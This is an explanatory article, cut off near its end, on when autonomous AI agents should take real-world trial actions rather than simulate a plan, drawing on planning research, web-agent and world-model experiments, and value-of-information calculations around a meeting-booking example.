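# Testing a plan by acting: when autonomous AI agents should try things in the real world, and what side effects follow

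## What a trial action is and why planners take them

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person directing each step. It may be a robot, a program that issues commands to an operating system, or a language model that can browse the web, send mail and fill in forms. A plan is a set of actions, with some order among them, that should achieve the goal. The plan is feasible if the agent can carry out every step and the steps have the results the plan relies on. An agent usually knows only part of what feasibility depends on, so a plan that looks sound can still fail partway through, for example because a door is locked.

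When an agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether a step will work, it can simulate the step, which means predicting what the step would do without carrying it out. The prediction comes from a world model, which can be a language model, a trained network, a program, or a copy of the system in question. Some systems come with a sandbox, an isolated copy or test version where actions don't affect the real system. Some tools have a dry run mode, which reports what the tool would do without changing anything. If none of these options works, the agent can take a trial action, which is a real-world action taken mainly to learn whether a plan, or a step of it, will work. For example, the agent submits a form, places a hold or sends an enquiry, then checks the response.

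Suppose a small institute has asked an agent to arrange a two-day meeting for 40 people at a particular venue. The venue's website shows a hall of about the right size, but it doesn't show whether the venue can host this meeting on the planned dates. Hotel rooms, catering and invitations all depend on the hall. The agent could keep reading and predicting, or it could write to the venue, put a hold on the dates, or submit the booking form to see whether it goes through.

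The institute is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The venue's staff, the caterer and the guests are third parties, because the agent's actions affect them but it does not work for them. The agent's scope is the set of systems, people, money and kinds of action that the principal has allowed it to use. For instance, the institute may have allowed it to write to venues but not to pay a deposit.

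If an agent places a hold on a hall to see whether the dates are free, another group that calls the same afternoon may be told that the hall is taken. That is a side effect, a change the action causes that isn't part of its purpose. The hold may also create a commitment, which is an obligation or expectation towards someone else, as an order, a booking or a promise does. An action is reversible if the agent can restore things exactly, compensable if it can make up for the change at a bounded cost (such as a cancellation fee), and irreversible if it can do neither. The intended benefit is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns something before it decides. The venue's reply has no such value if the agent would book the hall regardless.

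### Getting on with the plan and finding out

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, distinguish pragmatic actions, which mainly move an agent towards its goal, from epistemic actions, which mainly reduce its uncertainty about the current state of things. In their example, a car is about to change lanes and the driver hasn't seen the blind spot. Changing lanes is pragmatic and checking the blind spot is epistemic. A simulated lane change may well succeed because the simulated futures happen to have no car in the blind spot. The driver needs to know whether a car is there now, and looking is a more direct way to find out than simulating more futures.

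Many actions both gather information and advance the plan. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), give the example of a driver told to try Western Avenue and take Ashland if Western is blocked. The driver finds out whether Western is blocked by going to its junction with Belmont and looking at the traffic. The trip to the junction is also progress on either route, because from there the driver can turn up Western or continue along Belmont to Ashland.

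Submitting the booking form in the meeting case also both provides information and changes something, though the change is less welcome here. If the booking goes through, the agent learns that the hall is free, but it has also reserved the hall. The definition of a trial action includes the word "mainly" because one action can have both effects. An email enquiry mostly provides information, while a paid booking mostly changes the situation, and the agent's purpose alone doesn't determine how much an action changes.

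### Leaping before looking

In the 1990s, researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to construct plans, argued about whether an agent should ever act without knowing that the action would work. In *Leap Before You Look* (1998), Golden argued that it sometimes should. He opens with a ravenous Pinocchio, who reaches for the lid of a pot and discovers that it is only painted on the wall. Pinocchio then searches boxes and drawers, most of which he has no particular reason to think contain food. People similarly try doors that turn out to be locked and try to copy files that turn out to be read-protected. In each case, they assume that some condition holds, act, and learn that it doesn't.

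Most planners of the time could not behave like this. They used knowledge preconditions, which required the agent to know that an action would achieve its purpose before executing it. A safe illustrates Golden's objection. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the combination is 31-24-15. The obvious way is to dial it. But if knowing the combination is a precondition of dialling, the agent must find out whether 31-24-15 is right before it is allowed to dial it, which makes a trivial goal impossible.

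His alternative was PUCCINI, the planner that controlled the Internet Softbot, a software agent that worked through Unix commands and internet resources. PUCCINI builds a plan backwards from the goal. It adds an action that would achieve the goal, then adds that action's preconditions to the list of goals. Each time, it records which effect is meant to satisfy which condition. This record, called a causal link, lets it detect any later step that would break the link.

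Golden then distinguishes the conditions a command needs to run from those it needs to have a particular effect. The Unix command *ls* runs on any directory, but it reveals the location of the file aips.tex only if the file is in that directory. A planner that must secure the second kind of condition in advance can't use *ls* to search for the file, because before listing a directory it would have to know that the file is there or move it there.

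A verification link removes the problem. The planner assumes that the condition holds, adds the action to the plan, and commits to checking the condition later. Golden writes this commitment as (*A*ₚ, *p*, *e*, *A*ₑ), where *A*ₚ is the action, *p* is the assumed condition on which its effect depends, and *e* is the observation, produced by the action *A*ₑ, that will confirm *p*. Planners already had a link for observing before acting, and Golden found that he could get the verification link by dropping the rule that the observation must come first. *A*ₑ can be the same action as *A*ₚ, as with *ls*, whose output shows whether the assumption behind running it was right.

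PUCCINI can act on an assumption without fooling itself because of the bookkeeping that goes with the link:

1. The check has to be an observation. Making the condition true afterwards is no use, because the effect depended on its being true when the agent acted.
2. Nothing in the plan may change the condition between the action and the check, or the check would reveal the wrong moment.
3. Until the check is in, the planner enters the action's hoped-for effects as unknown. It also holds back any step that needs those effects in order to run.

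Under the third rule, the agent in the meeting case may send the booking form without being sure it will get the hall, but it may not invite 40 people just because it has sent the form.

Golden's best example is printing. The command *lpr* sends a document to the printer but returns no information about what happened to it. To learn whether the print job exists, the agent has to run a second command, *lpq*, which is useful only after *lpr* has run. Golden says the Softbot team had been unable to solve this problem from the beginning, because an agent can't check whether a job has reached the queue before the job exists.

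Golden tested PUCCINI on ten representative goals, such as finding web pages, phone numbers and files, and changing permissions. With verification links it solved all ten. When it could no longer check after acting, except where one action did both, it solved eight, and with the links switched off altogether it solved two. On goals it could solve either way, the links made almost no difference to how many plans it searched. Golden concedes that the drop to two overstates the links' value, because he had written the descriptions of commands like *ls* with the links in mind. He therefore also ran an older planner, XII, which had its own descriptions. XII could attempt seven of the goals and solved four. Two of its three failures came from a limit on how it could express time, and only the third, the printing job, came from the lack of verification links. One goal is weak evidence for a general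 rule, but sending something and then checking whether it arrived is a very ordinary kind of goal.

Golden doesn't claim that agents should always act under uncertainty. An unhurried agent could try every combination of a safe, which he says would take about four hours, citing an estimate by the physicist Richard Feynman. But if the safe has an alarm, the agent should plan to learn the combination first. Most of the Softbot's goals involved searching and listing, and an agent can list a directory repeatedly without doing harm. Golden's argument shows that a rule against acting under uncertainty is too strong, but it offers little guidance on trials with harmful consequences.

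Today's language-model agents also face a version of the bookkeeping problem. Kumar and colleagues argue that world models for these agents mostly make predictions about candidate actions, leaving the language model to track what it does and doesn't know while also choosing what to do. They added a component that the agent could query about the current state, such as where an object might be, given the cupboards it had already opened. This improved performance in text-based games. Because they wrote the component by hand for each game, the result supports keeping an explicit record of uncertainty but doesn't show how an agent could get an accurate one.

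### Acting only when the plan needs it

PUCCINI treats executing an action as one of the choices it can make while planning. In *Hypothetical Planning*, Babaian considers this too permissive when queries are slow or expensive, and proposes that a planner execute an action only when it needs to. Her planner is the core of Writer's Aid, an assistant that finds papers for an author's bibliography.

The planner first looks for a plan that requires no new information. If it can't find one, it forms a hypothesis that a query could test. For example, if it has no record of where a paper is, it may suppose that the paper is in a particular collection. Before adding the query, it tries to derive the answer from what it already knows and from the steps already in the plan. If it can, it drops the query. Otherwise, it sets the plan's remaining goals aside, works out how to make the query executable,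 runs it, updates its knowledge, and returns to the remaining goals.

A plan can depend on more than one hypothesis. For example, it may depend on the paper being on the author's homepage and on the homepage's address being in a known index. The planner exhausts plans with fewer hypotheses before it tries plans with more, partly because Writer's Aid could not exhaust all the plans with up to two hypotheses in one go.

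A planner can't always plan in advance for everything it might find out. Babaian gives the example of a robot that must remove all fragile objects from a room with unknown contents. Because the robot can't plan a branch for each object ahead of time, it has to look first and then plan the rest.

The test of need looks like a clear improvement for trial actions that have downsides. An agent that can read the venue's capacity in last year's contract shouldn't ask the venue. But the guarantee is limited to sensing actions, which in Babaian's system by definition change nothing and only return information. That definition covers a database query but not a hold on a hall. Babaian leaves domains with irreversible actions to future work. She also suspends some goals, because planning further would be wasted if the hypothesis turned out false. That is reasonable, but it means the agent starts to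 act with much of its plan unwritten.

### When to stop planning and look

Experiments from a few years earlier show how that can go wrong. In 1990 Olawsky and Gini identified two general strategies for switching between planning and execution. *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, by Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini, compared them over thousands of runs of a planner called BUMP. Under Stop and Execute, the planner halts as soon as it meets a goal that depends on a fact it has planned to sense. The robot then carries out the sensing step and every step before it in the unfinished plan. Under Continue Elsewhere, the planner sets that goal aside and plans everything else it can before the robot moves.

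The robot stood in a room with three open tool boxes holding wrenches and bolts. It had to bolt each box shut with a particular bolt, using a wrench of matching size. It knew where everything was but sometimes needed a sensor to find out a bolt's size. The characteristic mistake was to bolt a box shut and then discover that the wrench for a later bolt was inside, which Krebsbach and colleagues call premature action. They counted a run as a success only if the robot never had to undo anything.

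With every bolt size known, Stop and Execute succeeded every time. Its average success rate fell to 75% with one size unknown, 54% with two and 37% with three. Continue Elsewhere did better with one unknown, usually worse with two, and clearly worse with three, at 22%. Planning further before moving can reveal, before the robot closes box S, that it will need the wrench inside. But as the number of unknowns grows, the extra planning depends increasingly on arbitrary choices and is eventually of little use.

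The trouble came from the real steps the robot took around the sensing, while the planner still lacked information about what later goals would need. The sensing did no damage, because reading the size of a bolt doesn't change the bolt. The experiments included two remedies. One is to take the goals with unknowns first. With a single unknown bolt, Stop and Execute succeeded in every problem if it began with that bolt's box, and in 63% of problems otherwise. The other is a rule called Sense Before Closing, under which the robot does all its sensing before it closes anything. This solves the problem completely, but in the worst case the robot has to visit each box twice. The meeting agent would do the equivalent by getting every answer it needs about the hall, the rooms and the food before it signs anything for any of them.

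The robot could also assume a likely value for an unknown size instead of sensing it. The best success rates in the experiments were 67% with two unknowns and 37% with three, so with three unknowns and perfect sensors, sensing everything succeeds 37% of the time. Assuming one size, with probability *r* of being right, leaves two unknowns and succeeds with probability 0.67 × *r*. This is better than sensing everything when *r* exceeds 0.37/0.67, or about 0.55. Even a fairly unreliable guess can be more useful than a perfect measurement because the robot has the guess before it moves, when the measurement isn't yet available.

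I would not carry these particular numbers anywhere else.

They come from a toy world with three boxes, where a wrong guess leads only to a failed run. Pryor and Collins, summing up the 1990 work, conclude only that neither strategy had a clear advantage and that both sometimes led to plans that were inefficient or might fail.

### When the trial spoils the plan

Looking was harmless in the tool box world, but Pryor and Collins warn that information-gathering actions can change the world. An agent that takes one before it has a complete, workable plan may therefore make its goal impossible to reach.

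A simple example adapts an old puzzle from the planning literature. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. An agent that can X-ray the packages can find out which one to dunk. Suppose instead that it can't X-ray them, but that dropping a package would set off any bomb inside. Dropping a package would reveal whether it held the bomb, but no sound plan can include the drop, because it might cause an explosion. The agent can solve the puzzle without any information by dunking both packages, but an agent intent on finding out which package holds the bomb could easily miss this solution.

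A trial action can also disrupt the meeting plan in a less obvious way. Suppose the venue gives each client one provisional hold, good for three days, and the caterer takes a week to confirm. On Monday the agent places the hold just to see whether the dates are free, and they are. By the time the caterer confirms and the plan calls for a hold, the first one has expired and the agent can't place another.

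Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, avoids this by finishing the plan before executing any of it, with a branch for every outcome it can foresee. It makes each decision an explicit step in the plan and treats the information needed for that decision as a goal, so it can check whether gathering the information interferes with the steps before or after it. But Cassandra needs a separate branch for every possible combination to open a combination safe, and Pryor and Collins say the program is too slow for practical use. It also assumes that only the agent's own actions change anything, which is false when other people can book the same hall. Planning everything first can therefore work for small, closed problems. An agent in a larger world will have to act on a partial plan at some point, and the most it can do is look far enough ahead to see what the trial might use up or break.

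A failed trial can also damage the fallback. In another of Pryor and Collins's examples, an agent kicks a locked door. Either the lock breaks and the door opens, or the agent breaks its foot and has to pick the lock instead. Picking requires an intact lock, and the kick may have damaged it. Cassandra therefore adds a test to the decision after the kick, so that the agent picks the lock only if it is still intact.

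## Checking a plan without acting

Cassandra could look ahead because someone had written down what each of its actions does. Nobody has done that for most websites, let alone for a venue's events office, so researchers have tried using language models as world models. The training data of a model trained on much of the web includes many booking pages, so the model may be able to predict what clicking "Reserve" would do before anyone clicks it.

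### One click ahead

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an early web agent that works this way, called WebDreamer. Ordinary websites are full of actions that change something, often for good. On Amazon alone, a user can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings. WebDreamer predicts what its options would do before it takes one of them. On each page it goes through the following steps:

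1. A language model reads the task and the page and proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box.
2. The model goes back over the list and drops actions that have little to do with the task.
3. For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change.
4. The model scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer repeats the prediction and scoring several times for each action and averages the scores.
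5. WebDreamer executes the action with the highest average, looks at the page that actually appears, and starts again.

Control engineers call this model predictive control. The agent takes only one real action after each round of predictions, then starts the next round from the real page. A wrong prediction can lead to a bad click, but the agent won't build on the page it imagined.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with two other agents on VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on three websites that researchers host themselves: classified ads, a shop and a forum modelled on Reddit. One agent picked each action without looking ahead. The other used tree search, trying different paths by actually clicking through them and going back when one looked poor. All three agents used GPT-4o.

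| | No lookahead | Simulation | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Steps per task, classified ads | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Steps per task, forum | 5.1 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
| Steps per task, shop | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| Seconds per task, classified ads | 68 | 184 | 749 |
| Seconds per task, forum | 84 | 234 | 972 |
| Seconds per task, shop | 88 | 179 | 786 |

These percentages mean that the agent completed 41 tasks without lookahead, 55 with simulation and 61 with real trials. Simulation added 14 tasks and real trials added 20, but simulation took only about a quarter as long. (Another table in the same paper lists simulation at 23.2%, which is one task fewer.) The six-task difference between simulation and real trials could easily be due to chance.

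The agent that used real trials also had the advantage of being able to reset the website. To return to an earlier page, it reset the whole site and repeated the clicks it had recorded on the way there. Nobody can reset a live shop to undo an agent's order, so Gu and colleagues could run this kind of search only on the self-hosted sites. They could run WebDreamer on live sites, where it raised success from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark and from 20.2% to 25% on the 104 tasks of the Mind2Web-Live benchmark.

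Gu and colleagues tested whether the predictions helped or whether the agent gained only from considering several options before choosing. They removed the prediction step, so that the model scored the proposed actions directly. This version did slightly better than no lookahead but much worse than the full system, so the predictions accounted for some of the gain.

WebDreamer did best when it predicted only one step ahead, though with two or three steps it still beat the agent without lookahead. To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page that it has only predicted. It tended to propose whatever would finish the task, even if the predicted page offered no such action. Every path then seemed to lead to a good result, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. In the meeting case, an agent might simulate clicking "Reserve" on any venue's website and then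 predict a confirmation page, even for venues that only take bookings by phone.

PUCCINI's rule about unconfirmed effects guarded against this, but a language model that simulates several steps in a row has no such rule unless someone adds one.

### When the simulator is never wrong

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a better one would presumably make better predictions, but that may not be enough. In January 2026, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested what agents do when they can choose between simulating and acting. For the tasks that involved taking actions, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so errors in its predictions can't explain the results.

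The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a household scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. At each turn the agent named an action and chose whether to try it in the copy or take it for real. Qian and colleagues ran the tasks in three modes. In one, the agent knew about the simulator and could use it freely. In another, it didn't know the simulator existed. In the third, they told it to simulate its actions before taking them.

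They tested nine models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen2.5-VL in three sizes (7B, 32B and 72B). With the simulator available, the average success rate fell by four to eight percentage points for six of the nine. It didn't change for the smallest Qwen model, and rose by two points for GPT-5-mini and one for GPT-5. Forcing the agents to simulate lowered performance further.

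Some models rarely used the simulator. The smallest Qwen model used it at least once in 6.6% of runs, GPT-4o in 18% and GPT-5 in 21%. But low use can't fully explain the poor results, because Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in 99.6% of runs and its performance fell the most. GPT-5 improved most in the frozen lake (from 77% to 89%) and Sokoban (from 6% to 14%), where a single wrong move can lose the game.

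Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Several models used the generator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Accuracy barely changed. The generator sometimes produced faulty images, so these results are harder to interpret than those from the exact copy.

When agents did simulate, they often misused the result. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misuse at about 15%. Some agents misread the predicted outcome, and others kept simulating and replanning without getting closer to the goal. Agents tended to do worse in runs with more simulation, though this may partly be because they simulate more when a task is hard. GPT-4o helped sort the failures into types, so the proportions are rough.

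Agents also failed by asking the simulator to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues saw this mostly in the picture questions, where an agent with a wrong guess asked for a scene that fitted it, got one, and became more confident. They suggest simulating several rival possibilities and comparing the results with what the agent can see.

WebDreamer already does something like this. It follows a fixed procedure for when to simulate and treats every candidate action the same way. This might explain why WebDreamer did better with an unreliable simulator while most of these agents did worse with a perfect one, although the tasks also differed. An agent for the meeting should probably not have to decide at every step whether to simulate the next one.

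All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. The result is a reason for anyone choosing a current model to test it with and without a simulator.

### When other people also move

In Qian and colleagues' tasks, the environment changed only when the agent acted, but a venue's diary also changes when other people call. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (October 2026), Ni, Liu and colleagues tested language models as simulators of settings that several actors can change, using records from the board game Diplomacy and from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events.

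In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. In each round they write their orders in secret, and then all the orders take effect together. A program called the game engine works out the result exactly. A player who knew everyone's orders could calculate the next board, so the difficulty lies in the orders of the other six. Ni and colleagues write the prediction problem in a form that separates the two parts:

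P(result | history, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | history, own action) × P(result | history, everyone's actions)

The sum runs over everything the others might do. The term P(others' actions | …) is a forecast of people's choices, and P(result | history, everyone's actions) describes what happens once everyone has chosen.

Ni and colleagues then measured how much of the difficulty came from other people's choices by testing each model with and without the other players' orders. Qwen3-8B, a small model they trained on 20,000 examples, predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time with everyone's orders and 20.8% with only the agent's own. GPT-6-Sol, which had no such training, was right 40.5% of the time with everyone's orders and 7.5% with only the agent's own. In the rounds where units move and fight, no model did better than a crude rule that the agent's own orders all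 succeed and everyone else does nothing, which was right 1.9% of the time.

With more training data, the model learned the rules but very little about the players. After training on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% when it had everyone's orders, but only 24.4% when it didn't. Bigger models and longer histories didn't close the gap either. In games where players could talk, giving the models the agent's messages helped little.

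The errors made plans look better than they were. Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten rounds from each of 500 starting positions, against six opponents controlled by a program. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres, the cities players compete for, as it had at the start. It succeeded 65% of the time in the real game engine. In games simulated by language models, which had to guess the opponents' moves, it succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. When Ni and colleagues replayed the orders from those simulated games in the real engine, the orders succeeded only 38% to 42% of the time.

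The replay is a harsh test because the agent wrote its orders for an imagined board and couldn't revise them when the real board turned out differently. An agent that checked the real board after every round, as WebDreamer checks the page after every click, would presumably do better. But the imagined results were too optimistic even before the replay. In three of the four models, the agent won about 83% of its imagined games, against 65% for the same agent in the engine. When the models were given everyone's orders, the imagined success rate was below the real one for all four.

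In another experiment, the agent drew up several sets of orders, used a model to predict the board after each, and chose the set with the best predicted result. Giving it more options raised the predicted gain but hardly changed the real gain. When forecasts contain errors, the most attractive one is likely to be too optimistic, and a longer list offers more such errors to choose from. An agent that imagines writing to twenty venues and picks the most promising reply may therefore pick the venue it understands least. When the opponents' orders were known, choosing among ten options worked almost as well with the best-trained model as with the engine.

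Information about other people's choices improves a prediction less when those choices have less influence on the result. Ni and colleagues had the models predict whether a price on Polymarket would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Information about the other traders' orders improved one trained model's accuracy by about 22 percentage points when the agent did nothing, but by about one point when the agent placed a large order, because the large order moved the price.

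The Diplomacy opponents were programs with a fixed way of playing, so the planning figures may not carry over to people. Simulated people can also differ from real ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes a comparison by Zhou and colleagues of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, which made the agents' tasks easier than they would have been with people. A language model that plays the venue's manager is likely to be too agreeable as well.

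The survey also describes work by Gupta and colleagues in which language models often failed to predict how one change in a partly visible company system would set off others. So an agent can't rely on a simulation to predict an action's side effects either.

### How far the predictions hold

The survey reports that trained models predict a single step with about 99% accuracy in structured text worlds, such as games about household chores or school science experiments, but do markedly worse in open-ended ones, such as a simulated web shop. Small errors add up over a long plan. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step prediction is entirely right about 82% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 12%.

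A high average can also hide the one error that matters. In the survey's example, a predicted shop page is almost identical to the real one but leaves out the product the agent is looking for. Similarly, a predicted email from the venue could get the greeting, the prices and the parking right but the dates wrong.

When the rules are fixed and can be written down, Li and colleagues favour a program over a language model's prediction. A program gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check its steps. For example, the meeting agent should calculate the bill from the venue's price list instead of asking a language model to predict it. The agent still has to check that its rules are current, because websites and software interfaces change.

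Many systems are too large or too private to copy, which rules out the kind of simulator that Qian and colleagues used. A company may have millions of files with different access rights. Trying several plans at once in the live system doesn't work well either. If one plan deletes a record that the others need, the agent learns nothing reliable about those other plans.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way round this. Its simulator may send read-only queries to the real system before predicting what an action would do. It can open a file, list records or look something up, and run a short program to work out the exact result. The queries are sensing actions as Babaian uses the term, but here they improve a simulation.

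The simulator can choose each read after seeing the result of the last one, which can reduce the number of reads it needs. To predict whether a refund will go through, it might read a customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy, and the policy to find an exception. Suppose such a chain has *D* lookups, with *K* possible places to look at each stage. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most *D* + 1 reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least (1 − δ − 1/β) × *K*ᴰ, where δ is its allowed error rate and β is the size in bits of the fact it is looking for. With three lookups, ten places at each stage, a 10% error rate and a ten-bit fact, the first simulator needs at most 4 reads and the second needs at least 800.

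Li and colleagues used their simulator to choose among candidate courses of action in three benchmarks of customer service, app and office tasks. On average, success was about 40 percentage points higher than with a language model that had to predict without looking anything up, and about 12 points higher than with a model trained to make such predictions. On harder office tasks, which involved three applications, success with GPT-5.4 as the simulator rose only from 26% with one candidate to 35% with sixteen.

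The method works only if the agent can read the information it needs. For example, if a venue publishes its calendar, the agent can check the dates there and then simulate the rest of the booking. It can't look up the dates if the venue keeps them only in a paper diary.

### Which doubts simulation can settle

To decide whether simulating a step will help, the agent can list what the result depends on and check where it would get each item. Simulation works for rules, file formats and the behaviour of known software, because the agent already knows them or can look them up. It doesn't work for facts the agent can't see or choices other people have yet to make. The simulator still returns an answer in those cases, but the answer is based on a guess. The meeting plan involves both kinds of uncertainty.

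| Doubt | What the answer depends on | Can simulation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the form accept a two-day booking? | The form's own rules | Yes, if the agent can read them |
| Will 40 people fit at tables? | Floor area and layout | Yes, if the venue publishes a floor plan |
| Is the total within budget? | Published prices | Yes, by calculation |
| Are the dates free? | The venue's diary | Only if the agent can read the diary |
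| Will the venue allow an outside caterer? | A rule or the manager's decision | Only if there is a written rule |

When the agent can't tell which kind of doubt it has, it can run the simulation once for each possible answer. Suppose it doesn't know whether the venue allows outside caterers. It follows the plan through once assuming that the venue does, and once assuming that it doesn't. If the institute is content to use the venue's own kitchen, the plan works both times and the agent can leave the question alone. If a guest needs kosher food that only an outside caterer can supply, the plan fails in the second run. More simulation won't show which assumption is true, so the agent has to find out from the venue.

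## Whether a trial is worth its cost

Someone at the venue has to read the agent's message and check the diary, and a hold may prevent another group from booking the date. Even when an agent has nothing useful left to simulate, it has to decide whether the answer is worth the burden on the institute and everyone else.

### The value of knowing first

Suppose a plan works with probability *p*. When the agent carries it out, the principal gains *V* if it works and loses *L* if it fails. A safe alternative is worth *B*. Without a trial, the agent should carry out the plan if its expected value, *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, is greater than *B*, and otherwise take the alternative.

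Now suppose the agent can run a conclusive trial, one that shows for certain whether the plan would work. It then goes ahead if the plan works and takes the alternative if it doesn't, so the average result is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*B*. The trial has a cost *c* to the principal and a cost *h* to other people. It is worth running if

*c* + *h* < [*pV* + (1 − *p*)*B*] − max[*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, *B*]

The right-hand side is the value of information.

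In the meeting case, suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the venue can host the group. A meeting there is worth 100 to the institute, in arbitrary units. If the agent books rooms and invites everyone and the venue then falls through, the institute loses 150. A plainer hotel nearby will certainly take the group, and a meeting there is worth 40.

Going ahead at once is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 on average, so without a trial the agent should choose the hotel, which is worth 40. A conclusive trial raises the average to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, so the trial is worth up to 82 − 40 = 42.

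A shorter way to calculate the same figure is to take the smaller of *p*(*V* − *B*) and (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*). An agent that would otherwise play safe gains *p*(*V* − *B*), because the trial may show that it can have the better venue. An agent that would otherwise go ahead gains (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*), because the trial may save it from a failure. Here the two amounts are 42 and 57, so the trial is worth 42. A trial is worth most when going ahead and playing safe are equally good, which in this example happens when *p* is 76%, not at even odds. The trial is then worth 45.6, compared with 9.5 when *p* is 95% and 6 when it is 10%.

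### What the agent can do with the answer

An early source for this way of thinking is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984). The paper considers a company bidding for a contract. The company doesn't know its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest competing bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. If it has to bid without learning either, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96.

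Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the two numbers before the company bid. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest competing bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. The competing bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because the company can do more with the information. A company that knows the lowest competing bid can bid just below it or stay out, whereas one that knows only its own cost can avoid bidding at a loss but still has to guess what bid will win.

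A clairvoyant is never wrong, so the company should pay no more for any real investigation into the same number than it would pay a clairvoyant. The 42 in the meeting case is likewise an upper limit, because a real manager may misread the diary, or confirm the dates and then discover a double booking.

### What a simulation leaves for the trial to add

Before trying anything, the agent might simulate the doubtful step. Suppose the simulation is right 80% of the time, both for plans that would work and for plans that would fail. Out of 100 plans like this one, 70 would work, and the simulation predicts success for 56 of them. The other 30 would fail, and it wrongly predicts success for 6. If the agent goes ahead whenever the simulation predicts success, it gains 56 × 100 and loses 6 × 150, a net gain of 4,700. In the other 38 cases it takes the hotel, which adds 1,520. The total is 6,220,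 or 62.2 per plan.

| What the agent does | Average result before costs |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead at once | 25 |
| Takes the hotel | 40 |
| Simulates, then chooses | 62.2 |
| Runs a conclusive trial, then chooses | 82 |

After the simulation, a conclusive trial can add at most 82 − 62.2 = 19.8 on average. Suppose the trial is a hold that causes the principal no loss but causes other people a loss of 25. The trial passes before the simulation, when it could add 42, but fails afterward because 25 is more than 19.8. Running the trial straight away would yield 82 − 25 = 57, which is less than the 62.2 from simulating, as long as the simulation uses up less than 5.2. An agent that applied the rule correctly but forgot to simulate first would then harm other people and get a worse overall result than it could have got by simulating alone.

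The 19.8 is an average over the simulation's two possible results, but an agent that has already run the simulation knows which one it got. The trial is worth 18.4 after a prediction of success and 22.1 after a prediction of failure, because in the second case the agent would otherwise give up a venue that still has a 37% chance of being available. A trial costing 20 would be worth running only after a prediction of failure.

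The words "whichever way the truth lies" matter because a simulator could also be right 70% of the time here by predicting a confirmation page for every venue. That prediction would be worthless, since it would be the same whether or not the hall was free. If the simulator does this, which is likely when the agent can't read the venue's diary, the trial is still worth the full 42.

### How agents weigh the cost of checking

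Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether language-model agents make this sort of trade-off. Their simplest task is a version of the Pandora's box puzzle. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of holding it. The agent can check a box or end the game by committing to one. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor, γ, so a check reduces the remaining prize by a tenth if γ is 0.9 and by four-fifths if γ is 0.2.

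The rule is to guess once the best box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check that box. Guessing is right above γ because a check reduces the expected reward to at most γ, even if it leaves the agent certain. The rule is exact when two boxes are left, since one check always reveals the answer. With more boxes, guessing can be best even when the probability is below γ. Suppose three boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.6. Guessing is worth 0.5. Checking the best box first is worth only 0.48, because if it is empty the agent still has to choose between the other two. An appendix by Ding and colleagues gives the exact method, which compares guessing with checking by working back from the last box.

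Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason at length before it answers, played 100 three-box games. When it was told the probabilities, it followed the best strategy in 94% of games and won an average prize of 0.625, against a possible 0.649. When it wasn't, it followed the best strategy in 23% and averaged 0.476. That gap is unsurprising, since nobody can pick the most likely box without knowing which it is. It is more telling that the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first. In one game without reasoning, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Guessing the most likely box immediately was worth 0.68, but the model checked the least likely box, then the most likely, and finally guessed the remaining one.

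The other task relevant to trials is closer to ordinary work. The agent has to answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which kind of quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the first row. It can run a test that reveals one of these, or write code based on its best guess and run it. The file's name gives hints, and the agent can try again if the code fails. Every test and every code run shrinks the final score. Depending on the task, a code run shrinks it half as much as a test, the same amount, twice as much or four times as much.

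Ding and colleagues compared the original model with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores. They ran each with and without explicit probabilities for the file's format, which a small separate program had learned to estimate from filenames.

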